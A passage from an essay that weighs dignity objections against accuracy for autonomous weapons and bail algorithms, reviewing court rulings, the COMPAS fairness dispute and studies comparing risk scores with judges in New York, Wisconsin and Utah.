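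The army can still point out that it hits civilians only by mistake, but it is hard to explain to them why that should matter so much, since a woman whose house is about to be hit gains nothing from the army aiming at someone else. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* makes a similar objection to the distinction between doing and allowing harm, arguing that it isn't important to potential victims in the right way.

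### Agreeing before anyone knows who is at risk

Suppose the area's 100,000 people include the fighters, and a woman among the 100,000 doesn't know whether she is a fighter or a civilian. Her chance of being selected as a target is 1 in 100, and using the machine reduces her risk of a mistaken death by 1 in 5,000. She should prefer human soldiers only if the dignity wrong weighs more than a fiftieth of a life. The break-even weight is the same as before, but each person weighs her own risks, so nobody has to sacrifice one person's interests to another's.

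Simpson and Müller think that enemy civilians could reasonably agree to the lower risk from robots. They consider the objection that being hunted by a robot is so horrifying that many people would prefer a higher risk of dying at human hands, much as some shoppers would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes tax. They expect the horror to fade, as reluctance to use self-checkouts did. It may, but in the meantime a villager can reasonably prefer the higher risk for himself. However, the army can't expose him to that risk without also exposing neighbours who would rather be safer.

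Real fighters know they are fighters. They suffer most of the dignity wrong and get little of the protection, so they have less reason to agree. The argument works better for criminal justice, since most people don't know whether they will be wrongly accused or attacked by a wrongly released prisoner. They would each have a reason to prefer a machine that made both mistakes less often. Even here, a young man in a heavily policed neighbourhood can guess his chances of being accused better than a retired teacher can.

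Some philosophers combine prohibitions on harming people with a duty to do what is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2023) argues that this combination fails when people must make several decisions over time. The blog post *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* (2026) gives a simple version of the case. Three people are in closed suitcases, one on a bridge and two on the railway track below. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge will stop a train and save the two people on the track. Nobody knows who is where, so pushing raises each person's chance of survival from one in three to two in three.

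If pushing is right because everyone would want it, it seems odd that it should become wrong once someone opens the top suitcase and finds Anna. An army faces the same problem if everyone in the area would have agreed to the machine before the war, and the machine's sensors then find a particular man. Kowalczyk concludes that we should move towards a more consequentialist morality. A deontologist could instead deny that hypothetical agreement justifies anything, because nobody actually agreed. Someone who would have accepted a bet doesn't owe the money if nobody offered it to her. But what people would have chosen is good evidence of what is in their interest, and anyone who defends a policy as respecting them should have some reason for ignoring that evidence.

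### Whether people can waive their dignity

Real consent would be better than imagined consent, but it might not be enough to override a dignity claim either. In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began earning money by letting customers at discotheques throw him onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of these events. A local court annulled the ban, but in 1995 France's highest administrative court restored it, ruling that respect for human dignity is part of public order.

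Wackenheim took his case to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) records his arguments that there was no work for people like him in France, that the ban was itself an affront to his dignity, and that dignity consists in having a job. The committee decided only whether the ban discriminated against him, and found no violation because France had objective and reasonable grounds for it, including considerations of dignity. It rejected most of his other complaints without considering their merits, so it did not settle the general question of when someone may waive his dignity.

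The commentary *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* describes a tension in the case between human rights as a protection of dignity and as a protection of people's own choices. If France was right, soldiers might be unable to let their enemies target them by machine, even if both armies wanted such an agreement. Dignity would limit what people may do to one another, regardless of what they think about it.

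A state that protects someone's dignity against his wishes can't justify this by pointing to his complaint, because he has none. It has to appeal to the dignity of others like him, or to the kind of society it wants. Those may be good reasons to close down a cruel entertainment, but they are much weaker reasons to let people die. Wackenheim lost his job because of the ban, and it is hard to believe that the French courts would have upheld it if 20 people had died as a result.

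### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld dignity when lives were at stake. It struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down airliners that hijackers mean to use as weapons. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the court objected that the state would be killing the passengers and crew "as a means to save others". DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006) quotes the court's president as calling the protection of dignity "strict".

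The court rejected several arguments for shooting down the plane. It called the idea that passengers consent to this when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It said that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, so it didn't matter that the passengers might be about to die anyway. It also said that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but may use only constitutional means to do so. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity can cite this limit against the claim that a state must use whatever weapon saves the most lives.

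The rest of the court's reasoning helps the objection less. The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board. It reasoned that holding attackers responsible for their choices respects them as persons, and that they can save themselves by turning away. Most of the machine's targets are more like the attackers than the passengers, though a sleeping conscript has chosen much less than a hijacker. In the 1,000 strikes, the civilians are most like the passengers, and more of them die if the machine is refused.

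In the airliner case, the state could also avoid killing anyone by not firing, and the hijackers would then kill the people on the ground. The army in the example has already decided to fire. The air force would have killed the passengers to save others, whereas the army doesn't attack the fighters in order to save the 20 civilians.

The ruling was also partly about accuracy. Pilots and cabin crew told the court that officials on the ground would have to decide within minutes and on unreliable information, and the court said it was inconceivable to allow innocent people to be deliberately killed, especially amid such uncertainty. Better information would have answered the concern about uncertainty, but not the court's claim that the passengers' dignity ruled out killing them.

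The court limited its ruling to the use of the armed forces outside war, so it didn't decide what dignity requires on a battlefield. Its general test is whether the state treats someone in a way that calls into question their status as a person with rights. A German court that applied this test to autonomous weapons would still have to decide whether letting a machine select an enemy soldier as a target treats the soldier that way. If the court decided that it does, the 20 lives would probably not change its answer.

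## How to test whether the machine is more accurate or fairer

So far the 20 lives saved in the 1,000-strike example have been an assumption. In practice, someone has to find out how many mistakes the machine and people each make in the same cases, and which mistakes are worse. That is hard even for bail, where courts keep good records, and much harder in war.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial and stay out of trouble only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier human decisions determined whose outcomes anyone could observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says that past bail decisions "censor the outcomes" that risk scores are meant to predict.

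Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases, and a machine then works through the same files.

| Invented figures | Judge released | Judge jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine would release | 600 people, 60 got into trouble | 100 people, outcome unknown |
| Machine would jail | 200 people, 80 got into trouble | 100 people, outcome unknown |

The judge made 140 false negatives, but nobody can count her false positives, because they are hidden among the 200 people in jail. The machine's false negatives are uncertain too, because it would have released 100 people whom the judge jailed.

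The 100 defendants whom only the machine would release may be more dangerous than their files suggest, because the judge may have had reasons that the files don't record, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom. If researchers assume that these 100 would have behaved like the 600 whom both would release, 10% of whom got into trouble, they could credit the machine for releases that would have gone badly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still gives only a range of possible answers for such cases, unless researchers add assumptions about how judges choose whom to release.

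Even the outcomes that courts see can be misleading. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that designers choose what an algorithm predicts, and that being arrested again is not the same as committing another crime. Some people offend and are never caught, and police arrest some who did nothing. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look riskier than equally law-abiding people elsewhere. A machine could therefore become better at predicting arrests without becoming better at predicting crime.

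### Comparing lenient and strict judges

One remedy relies on the fact that which judge hears a case often depends only on who is working that day. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used it to test an algorithm on New York City cases. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 180 get into trouble. The strict one releases 800, of whom 150 do.
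2. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and let the machine jail the 100 it rates riskiest. The machine has now jailed as many people as the strict judge.
3. Because the lenient judge released all 900, the researchers know what every one of those 100 did. If 50 of them got into trouble, the machine would have cut the total from 180 to 130, while the strict judge only got it down to 150.

No outcome is missing, but the method tests only the choice of whom to jail in addition to the people the lenient judge jailed. It can't show what would happen if the machine released people whom even lenient judges lock up. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that from the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. They found that the algorithm still did better under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen.

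### Extrapolating to the people judges jailed

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, also used the nearly random assignment of judges, but to estimate the missing outcomes. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Otherwise a judge could look better at predicting trouble just because she jailed more people.

Suppose a judge releases 70% of her defendants, and 18% of those get into trouble. An algorithm with the same release rate would release the 70% with the lowest risk scores. The researchers need to know how many of these defendants would get into trouble if the court released them all, but every judge jails some of them.

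They can, however, compare several judges. For example, one judge might release 70% of the low-score group and 10% of those released get into trouble, another releases 80% and 12% do, and a third releases 90% and 14% do. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives 16%, which is lower than the judge's 18%, so the algorithm would have done better with the same number of releases. The researchers then repeat this with other cutoffs for judges who release more or fewer people, and count how many judges do better than the algorithm after allowing for chance.

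This method covers people whom the most lenient judges would jail, but it assumes that the line continues. The most lenient judge jailed 10 of every 100 people in the low-score group, and about 13 others got into trouble. Without the assumption, the 10 he jailed might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 23%. With a range that wide, we can't tell whether the algorithm beats a judge at 18%. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating, including one that used bounds of this kind, and got similar results.

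### Showing judges the score at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, the same judge chose between releasing the defendant on a promise to return and demanding cash bail. The judge saw a risk score based on the defendant's age and criminal history in a randomly chosen half of the cases, and decided without it in the rest.

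Because the cases were split at random, about the same number of people in each half would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. Nobody knows that number, but it cancels out when the two halves are compared. Suppose that, per 100 cases, the judge releases 60 people who stay out of trouble when she doesn't see the score and 63 when she does. Then seeing the score must have spared 3 people an unnecessary bail order, whether the total who would have stayed out of trouble is 70 or 90.

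The machine never decided a case by itself, but the researchers could work out what it would have recommended in each one. Where it agreed with the judge, both would have made the same mistakes, so only the disagreements affect the comparison. In the earlier table, the judge released 200 people whom the machine would have jailed. Of these, 120 behaved well and 80 got into trouble, so the machine would have added 120 false positives and removed 80 false negatives. The outcomes of the 100 people whom only the judge jailed are unknown, so the researchers calculate the result twice, once as if all 100 would have got into trouble and once as if none would.

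In the first case, the machine makes 140 more mistakes than the judge, and in the second it makes 60 fewer, so we can't tell which makes fewer mistakes overall. But the machine makes between 20 and 120 more false positives in either case, so it jails more people who didn't need to be in jail. The randomised halves can narrow these ranges, since the judge may have released people in one half who resemble those she jailed in the other.

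A court can run this experiment even if the law requires a human to make the final decision. Researchers can also use the records to test a machine that wasn't part of the trial, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with a language model. One limitation is that they judged each decision only by what the person would have done if released without bail, so a bail order for someone who would have behaved well counts as a false positive even if he paid and went home.

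### How much each kind of mistake counts

Even with complete data, no one can tell which decision-maker is better without deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. For example, a machine could make fewer mistakes than a judge but jail more people unnecessarily.

| Per 1,000 defendants | False positives | False negatives | Total if both count equally | Total if false positives count double |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
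| Judge | 100 | 120 | 220 | 320 |
| Machine | 140 | 60 | 200 | 340 |

The machine makes 40 more false positives and 60 fewer false negatives, so its errors are worse overall if a false positive counts more than 60/40, or 1.5, times as much as a false negative. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was preferable to the risk score if an unnecessary bail order counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ended in a new arrest. At lower weights, the data weren't always enough to tell which was better.

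The weights also determine how a machine should behave. If a false positive counts *w* times as much as a false negative, and a defendant's chance of getting into trouble is *p*, then jailing him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w* and releasing him has an expected cost of *p*. The machine should jail him only if

*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

If false positives and false negatives count equally, the threshold is 50%. If a false positive counts double, the threshold rises to about 67%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tried different weights on data from Florida, and one set produced a threshold of 15%, with many more people detained. By the formula above, a 15% threshold means that a false negative counts as almost six times as bad as a false positive.

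No statistical method can determine how much weight each kind of mistake should get. Two months in jail, about the average stay in New York City, is much worse than a missed court date and much less bad than a murder, yet a simple count of mistakes treats the missed date and the murder as equal. People who care about dignity may also think it worse for the state to jail a harmless person than to fail to stop a crime. That view is respectable, but it supports building a machine with a higher threshold for jailing people rather than preferring a judge.

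The 1,000-strike example avoids this problem by assuming that humans and the machine let the same number of fighters escape. If the machine let 100 more escape, and one in ten of them later killed someone, those 10 deaths would offset half of the 20 lives the machine saved.

### Why fairness to two groups can conflict

A machine might make fewer mistakes overall and still treat one group worse than another. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a commercial score that rates defendants' risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, counting any score above 4 as "higher risk".

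| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied, citing the last row, that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Both had their figures roughly right, though *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the journalists had assembled their data. Correcting it lowered the overall rate of new arrests from 45% to 36% but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

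The two sides wanted different things, and no adjustment to the score could have satisfied both. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A would reoffend if released, but only 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a machine flags 80% of those who would reoffend and 20% of those who wouldn't.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and would reoffend | 40 | 16 | 16 |
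| Flagged and would not | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who would reoffend | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |

If the error rates are equal, a flagged person has an 80% chance of reoffending in group A but only a 50% chance in group B. A judge who treats flagged people alike will be too harsh on group B. If the machine instead flags only 4 harmless people in group B, a flagged person in either group has an 80% chance of reoffending, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

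Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this result. They considered three conditions: a score of, say, 30% means a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, people who would reoffend have the same average score in each group, and people who wouldn't reoffend have the same average score in each group. No method can meet all three unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect predictions.

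*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a partial solution. A designer can make the scores mean the same thing in each group and separately adjust the high-risk and low-risk labels until the error rates match. This works for COMPAS, but the labels would still mean different things for different groups, as in the middle column of the table.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) denies that fairness requires equal error rates, and holds that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it might wrongly harm. One reason to agree is that error rates can fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose the police arrest 50 harmless people from group A and the machine wrongly flags 10 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. If the police arrested 50 more obviously harmless people from the group, and the machine flagged none of them, the rate would fall to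 10%. Nobody in group A would be better off, and 50 more people would have been arrested for nothing. Still, a large gap in false positive rates between groups is a good reason to check whether the machine relies on biased arrest records.

The theorem also applies to judges, so a court can't avoid the conflict by refusing the machine. This objection to machines depends on their accuracy, because perfect prediction would remove the conflict.

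### What anyone knows about weapons

In war, people often can't agree afterwards whether a strike was a mistake. A dead man beside a motorbike may have been a scout or a farmer, and his family, a human rights group and the army that killed him may give three different answers. Often nobody reaches the site to count the dead. Armies also keep most weapon tests secret, and a test result may not stay valid because the enemy adapts. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) explains how drones that use AI to home in on targets may make jamming less effective in Ukraine, and what decoy targets can do against them.

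The public evidence as of late 2026 is thin. According to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, the president of the defence company Shield AI puts the hit rate of munitions that use its software at 75% or higher in real conflicts. This figure is useful to a buyer, but a munition that aimed at the wrong house and hit it would also count as a hit.

A trial near Bakhmut in Ukraine comes closer to a test of an autonomous weapon. In *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*, Сизов (2026) relays a developer's account of drones that lost contact with their operators on entering an area, then searched for targets and attacked by themselves. People later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. The trial shows that the drones could kill soldiers, but not how often they would have attacked civilians or whether human pilots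 would have done better.

An army could learn more by running the machine silently while humans choose the targets, and recording what it would have attacked. Investigators would then concentrate on the cases where the machine and the humans disagreed, as in Dane County. In some cases, nobody would ever learn whether a man the humans left alone was a fighter. Even with perfect records, the army would need about 1,500 strikes by humans and 1,500 by the machine to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5 and 3 wrongful deaths per 100 strikes by the usual statistical standard.

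### A refusal based on reliability

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He added that these weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that the company had offered to help make the systems more reliable. His objection to the weapons therefore depends on accuracy, though his objection to mass surveillance does not. He published no error rates, and his claim about general-purpose AI models doesn't settle how well a narrower targeting system would perform.

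In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that overly restricted models might shut down during a military operation. So both sides appealed to reliability, and dignity played little part in the dispute over weapons. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case.

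### Who has to prove what

Ben-Michael and colleagues also chose a cautious rule for when a judge should follow the risk score. The judge keeps the decision unless following the score would lead to less harm even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the score, which makes sense where a mistake could take away someone's freedom and a court can easily go on as before.

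But caution can lead to more civilian deaths if the machine is better. Suppose an army thinks there is a 70% chance that the machine would wrongly kill 30 civilians over 1,000 strikes and a 30% chance that it would kill 70. On average it would kill 42, fewer than the 50 that humans would kill. The cautious rule still forbids the machine because it might kill 70. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* raises a related problem, since a country fighting for survival can't wait for the results of 3,000 strikes.

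If the state carries the burden of proof because it has the test data, it should have to produce evidence about its soldiers too. An army that has never counted the civilians its troops kill by mistake can't claim the machine is worse. Where the evidence is uncertain, the army could first use the machine in attacks far from civilians, and extend its use only as the machine's record improves.

### Whether doubt makes the dignity question idle

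If the machine would probably kill more people, dignity and lives do not conflict, because people who care about dignity and people who care only about deaths can both refuse it for now. But a treaty may last for decades while the machines improve, so the states negotiating it have to consider what they would do if the machines were known to be more accurate.

Doubt about whether the machine is better can make dignity more important. If the machine would certainly save 20 lives over 1,000 strikes, the break-even weight is 1/50 of a life. If it would save only 8 on average, as in the example with the 70% chance, the break-even weight falls to 1/125 of a life. A dignity wrong too small to justify refusing a machine known to be better could therefore justify refusing one that is only probably better.

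## Bail: algorithms compared with judges

Studies that compare bail algorithms with judges have reached conflicting results. An algorithm built for research looked much better than the judges in New York City, but a simpler score that courts use looked worse than the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin.

### The New York simulation

Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 758,027 people whom New York City police arrested between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm consists of many decision trees, each sorting defendants by a series of questions, such as whether someone has missed court before. Each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm used facts that judges also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. The researchers tested it on cases they had kept out of its training.

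The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss a required court date if released, because New York judges could legally consider only that risk. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so their headline 24.7% fall in "crime" is a fall in missed court dates and does not measure deaths.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives the figures from the version published in 2018. If the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, the city could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, it could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates, but it could not have had both gains in full.

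Of every 1,000 defendants, judges jailed roughly 280 and released the rest, about 15% of whom (roughly 110 people) missed court. The algorithm could have reduced the number who missed court to about 83, or the number jailed to about 163.

The judges left so much room for improvement because they often misjudged who was risky. They released almost half of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. Stricter judges also jailed safer defendants while releasing riskier ones. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the second most lenient fifth could have chosen all the additional people they jailed from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release risky people facing minor charges and jail safer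 people facing serious ones.

An algorithm that isn't given race can still treat racial groups differently, because race is correlated with the data it uses. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested a version that kept the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed no higher than their share among all defendants. In the simulation, this version still cut missed court dates by 23.0%, so racial balance reduced accuracy very little.

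A version of the algorithm trained to predict violent crime bears more directly on saving lives. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could have cut murders, rapes and robberies by released defendants by 57.3% without jailing more people. They also found a similar pattern of mistakes by judges in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. But all these gains are simulated. No court used the algorithm to decide whom to release or jail, and the estimates depend on assumptions about how jailed people would have behaved if released.

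### Whether the judges had reasons of their own

A judge who departs from the algorithm isn't necessarily mistaken. She may care about things it ignores, or know something the records leave out. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tested whether such reasons could explain judges' decisions in New York.

Suppose a judge releases a group of young white defendants, 45% of whom miss court. She jails another such group, of whom 30% would have missed court on the most pessimistic estimate. If she thinks it equally bad to jail a person from either group, she could have had fewer missed court dates by jailing some of the first group instead of the same number from the second. Neither her values nor any private knowledge can explain her choices, so she must have misjudged the risks. Economists would call her decisions inconsistent with maximising expected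 utility at accurate beliefs.

Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, all of whom had heard at least 5,000. When he allowed the judges' values to depend on a defendant's race and age, 5 of the 25 failed the test, or 20%. When he allowed them to depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony, 8 failed, or 32%. Both figures are minimums, because a judge who makes mistakes can still pass the test. Courthouse News mistook the 20%, which is the share of judges who failed, for how much more accurate algorithms would be than judges.

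The test can also classify a compassionate decision as a mistake. A judge might release a mother who is likely to miss court for lack of childcare, because jail would be so hard on her family. If the records don't mention the children, the judge seems unable to recognise a risky defendant. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, acknowledge that unrecorded family circumstances could distort the results in this way. They also note that New York changed its bail law in 2019, so the findings may not apply to its judges today.

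The worst mistakes involved the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm took over only those cases from the judges who failed the test. However he weighed missed court dates against needless detention, the results were at least as good as the judges' own, and with some weights they were up to 20% better. Handing over all of these judges' cases made the results up to 25% worse with some weights. The judges may therefore have known something useful about defendants with mid-range predicted risk.

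### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The algorithm in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment, a points score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to rate the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each on a scale of 1 to 6. It also flags a high risk of violence. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

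In the randomised trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, seeing the score made the judge agree with the algorithm's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly reduce mistakes. The judge still went against the recommendation in more than a quarter of cases.

The score alone would have made worse decisions than the judge. It would have led to cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and to significantly more mistakes overall for non-white defendants. The judge was clearly better only if a needless bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed offence, but the score alone was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

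These results come from interim data, but the trial's final report was no more encouraging. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of defendants were arrested again when the court had the score and 27% when it didn't. It found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either. The researchers' best guess is that the score sorted people poorly by risk and that bail did little. Only about 5% of defendants would have misbehaved without bail but behaved with it. Even a perfect score could therefore have prevented few offences in Dane County, though it could have spared many people a pointless bail order.

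In Pennington County, South Dakota, the same score was poor at predicting missed court dates and fair at predicting new arrests, according to Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025). It also predicted better for white people than for Native Americans.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the nine facts to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge, and it recommended needless bail more often in every group they examined. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so this result is only weak evidence of how a current model would do. But having only nine facts would limit a better model too, so a fairer test would provide the whole case file.

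A newer trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, found the opposite pattern, with judges harsher than the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,855 first-arrest cases in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. Judges who didn't see the score released about 18% of defendants without bail, and those who saw it released about 24%. In roughly half of cases, judges demanded bail although the score recommended release. Whether seeing the score improved their decisions depended on how much harm the researchers assumed bail does. The more harm they assumed, the better the judges did with the score.

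### Why the studies disagree

| | New York | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence | Simulation | Randomised trial | Randomised trial |
| Algorithm | Built from local records | National points score | National points score |
| Cases | 758,027 | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Main outcome | Missed court dates | New arrests | New arrests |
| Harsher decision-maker | Neither, when jailing rates were equal | The score | The judges |

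The last row explains much of the disagreement. When Kleinberg and colleagues compared missed court dates, they set the algorithm to jail the same share of defendants as the judges did, so it could do better only by choosing different people. In Dane County, the researchers tested the score's actual recommendations, which depended on a local formula as well as the predictions. If the formula recommends bail too readily, the score will look bad even if it ranks people well. The county could change the formula without changing the score. Utah's results are consistent with this explanation, since the same score was more lenient than the judges there.

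Unlike the points score, the New York algorithm also learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, and it used more facts about each defendant. But it does not seem to predict much better than the points score used in Wisconsin. Researchers often measure prediction by how often an algorithm gives a higher risk to a released person who got into trouble than to one who didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Rambachan's New York algorithm was right about 69% of the time, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 64% to 73% for six tools already in use, including the points score. These figures come from different groups of defendants, so they are only roughly comparable, but none of the tools comes close to certainty.

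The judges also differed in how well they ranked defendants by risk, and an algorithm can more easily outperform a judge who ranks them badly. Even within New York, Rambachan's test found prediction mistakes by some judges but not others. The decisions had different effects too, since a person in jail can't miss court, while a person who pays bail goes home and still can. Better predictions are therefore more useful to a court deciding whom to jail than to one deciding who must pay bail.

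Finally, the simulation assumed that every judge followed the algorithm's advice, while judges in the trials could ignore it. An accurate score does not improve decisions if judges ignore it when it is right. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### The case for using a bail algorithm

When Kleinberg and colleagues wrote, local jails in the United States held over 750,000 people at any one time, many of whom had not been convicted. Being jailed before trial can make people lose their jobs, and it makes a guilty verdict more likely. If a court could release two fifths of these defendants without increasing the number of missed court dates, it would need a very good reason not to.

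Bail suits an algorithm better than most legal decisions do. A New York bail judge had to predict only whether the defendant would return to court, while a trial judge has to decide what happened and what the law means. Replacing a poor prediction with a better one does not change the purpose of the bail decision. An algorithm also gives the same answer for two people with the same record, whereas with human judges the outcome depends partly on who is working that day.

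The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told Courthouse News that people need to discuss whom to jail, and that "An algorithm is the opposite of a conversation." She is right that accuracy can't determine how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify jailing someone who would have come back. But judges don't decide this through public discussion either; each applies their own threshold and may never state it. A court that adopts an algorithm has to write the threshold down, so the public can debate it.

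This is a strong case for the New York algorithm if it works in practice, and a weak case for the scores that courts already have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. A sensible court would build an algorithm from its own records, test it in a randomised trial, and start with the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, where Rambachan found the clearest mistakes. It could first let the algorithm release the lowest-risk defendants. That would avoid most of the dignity objection, because hardly anyone thinks that a machine wrongs people by releasing them.

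### Whether prediction ignores the individual

Suppose an algorithm gives Maria a 60% chance of missing court, and the court jails her. Four in ten people with a record like hers would have come back, and she may be one of them. She can complain that the court jailed her for what other people did, and that it treated her own choice about whether to return as an event to forecast. Even a perfectly fair and well-tested score would not answer this complaint, so the complaint is accuracy-independent unless the score can predict every person's choice with certainty.

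The usual reply is that judges also compare defendants with other people. A judge who jails Maria because she seems unreliable is comparing her with people who seemed unreliable before. Even evidence that sounds personal depends on such comparisons. Maria's ten-year record of keeping every court date counts in her favour only because people with such records usually go on keeping their dates.

Judges also tend to use fewer facts than they claim. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best explained the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Some human systems are even cruder. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes courts that set bail for minor offences from a rigid schedule. Release depended on the ability to pay, and many poor defendants stayed in jail. A court that follows such a schedule does not consider Maria as an individual.

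A defender of human judges can answer that a judge *could* notice what is different about Maria, even if many don't. Kleinberg and colleagues have some evidence on how judges use that ability. They trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions, then released defendants in order, starting with those it predicted judges were most likely to release. This algorithm did much better than the judges themselves. It was unaffected by things that influence judges but are missing from the records, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood. On average, responding to these things made the judges' decisions worse.

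That result weakens the claim that personal attention protects defendants, but it concerns averages. A judge who often misreads defendants may still be right to believe one who explains that he missed court last time because he was in hospital. An algorithm could also take this into account if the court let him correct his record before running it. In Utah, a human made every decision, but no defendant could explain anything at that stage. Maria's complaint there would be that nobody heard her, and having a human judge would not have resolved it.

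Risk scores do miss how a decision would affect a particular person. Two people may each have a 40% chance of being arrested again if released, but bail might keep one of them out of trouble and make no difference to the other. Imai and colleagues criticise ordinary risk scores for treating the two alike, and propose scores that also predict how a person would respond to each decision. This would make the court's treatment of Maria more individual, though it would still rely on what happened to other people.

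Maria might have a better complaint if the score used facts she can't control, such as being 19, and not just her choices, such as whether she attended court last year. Someone who thinks people should lose their freedom only because of their own conduct has good reason to remove age from the score, even if that makes it less accurate. But the same principle also rules out a judge's assumption that "young men never turn up", so it doesn't favour humans over machines.

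A critic could go further and say that nobody should be jailed because of a prediction. That is a serious objection to detention before trial, and it would keep Maria out of jail whether a judge or an algorithm decided her case. But if a court is going to detain people on predictions anyway, using less accurate predictions doesn't show them more respect.

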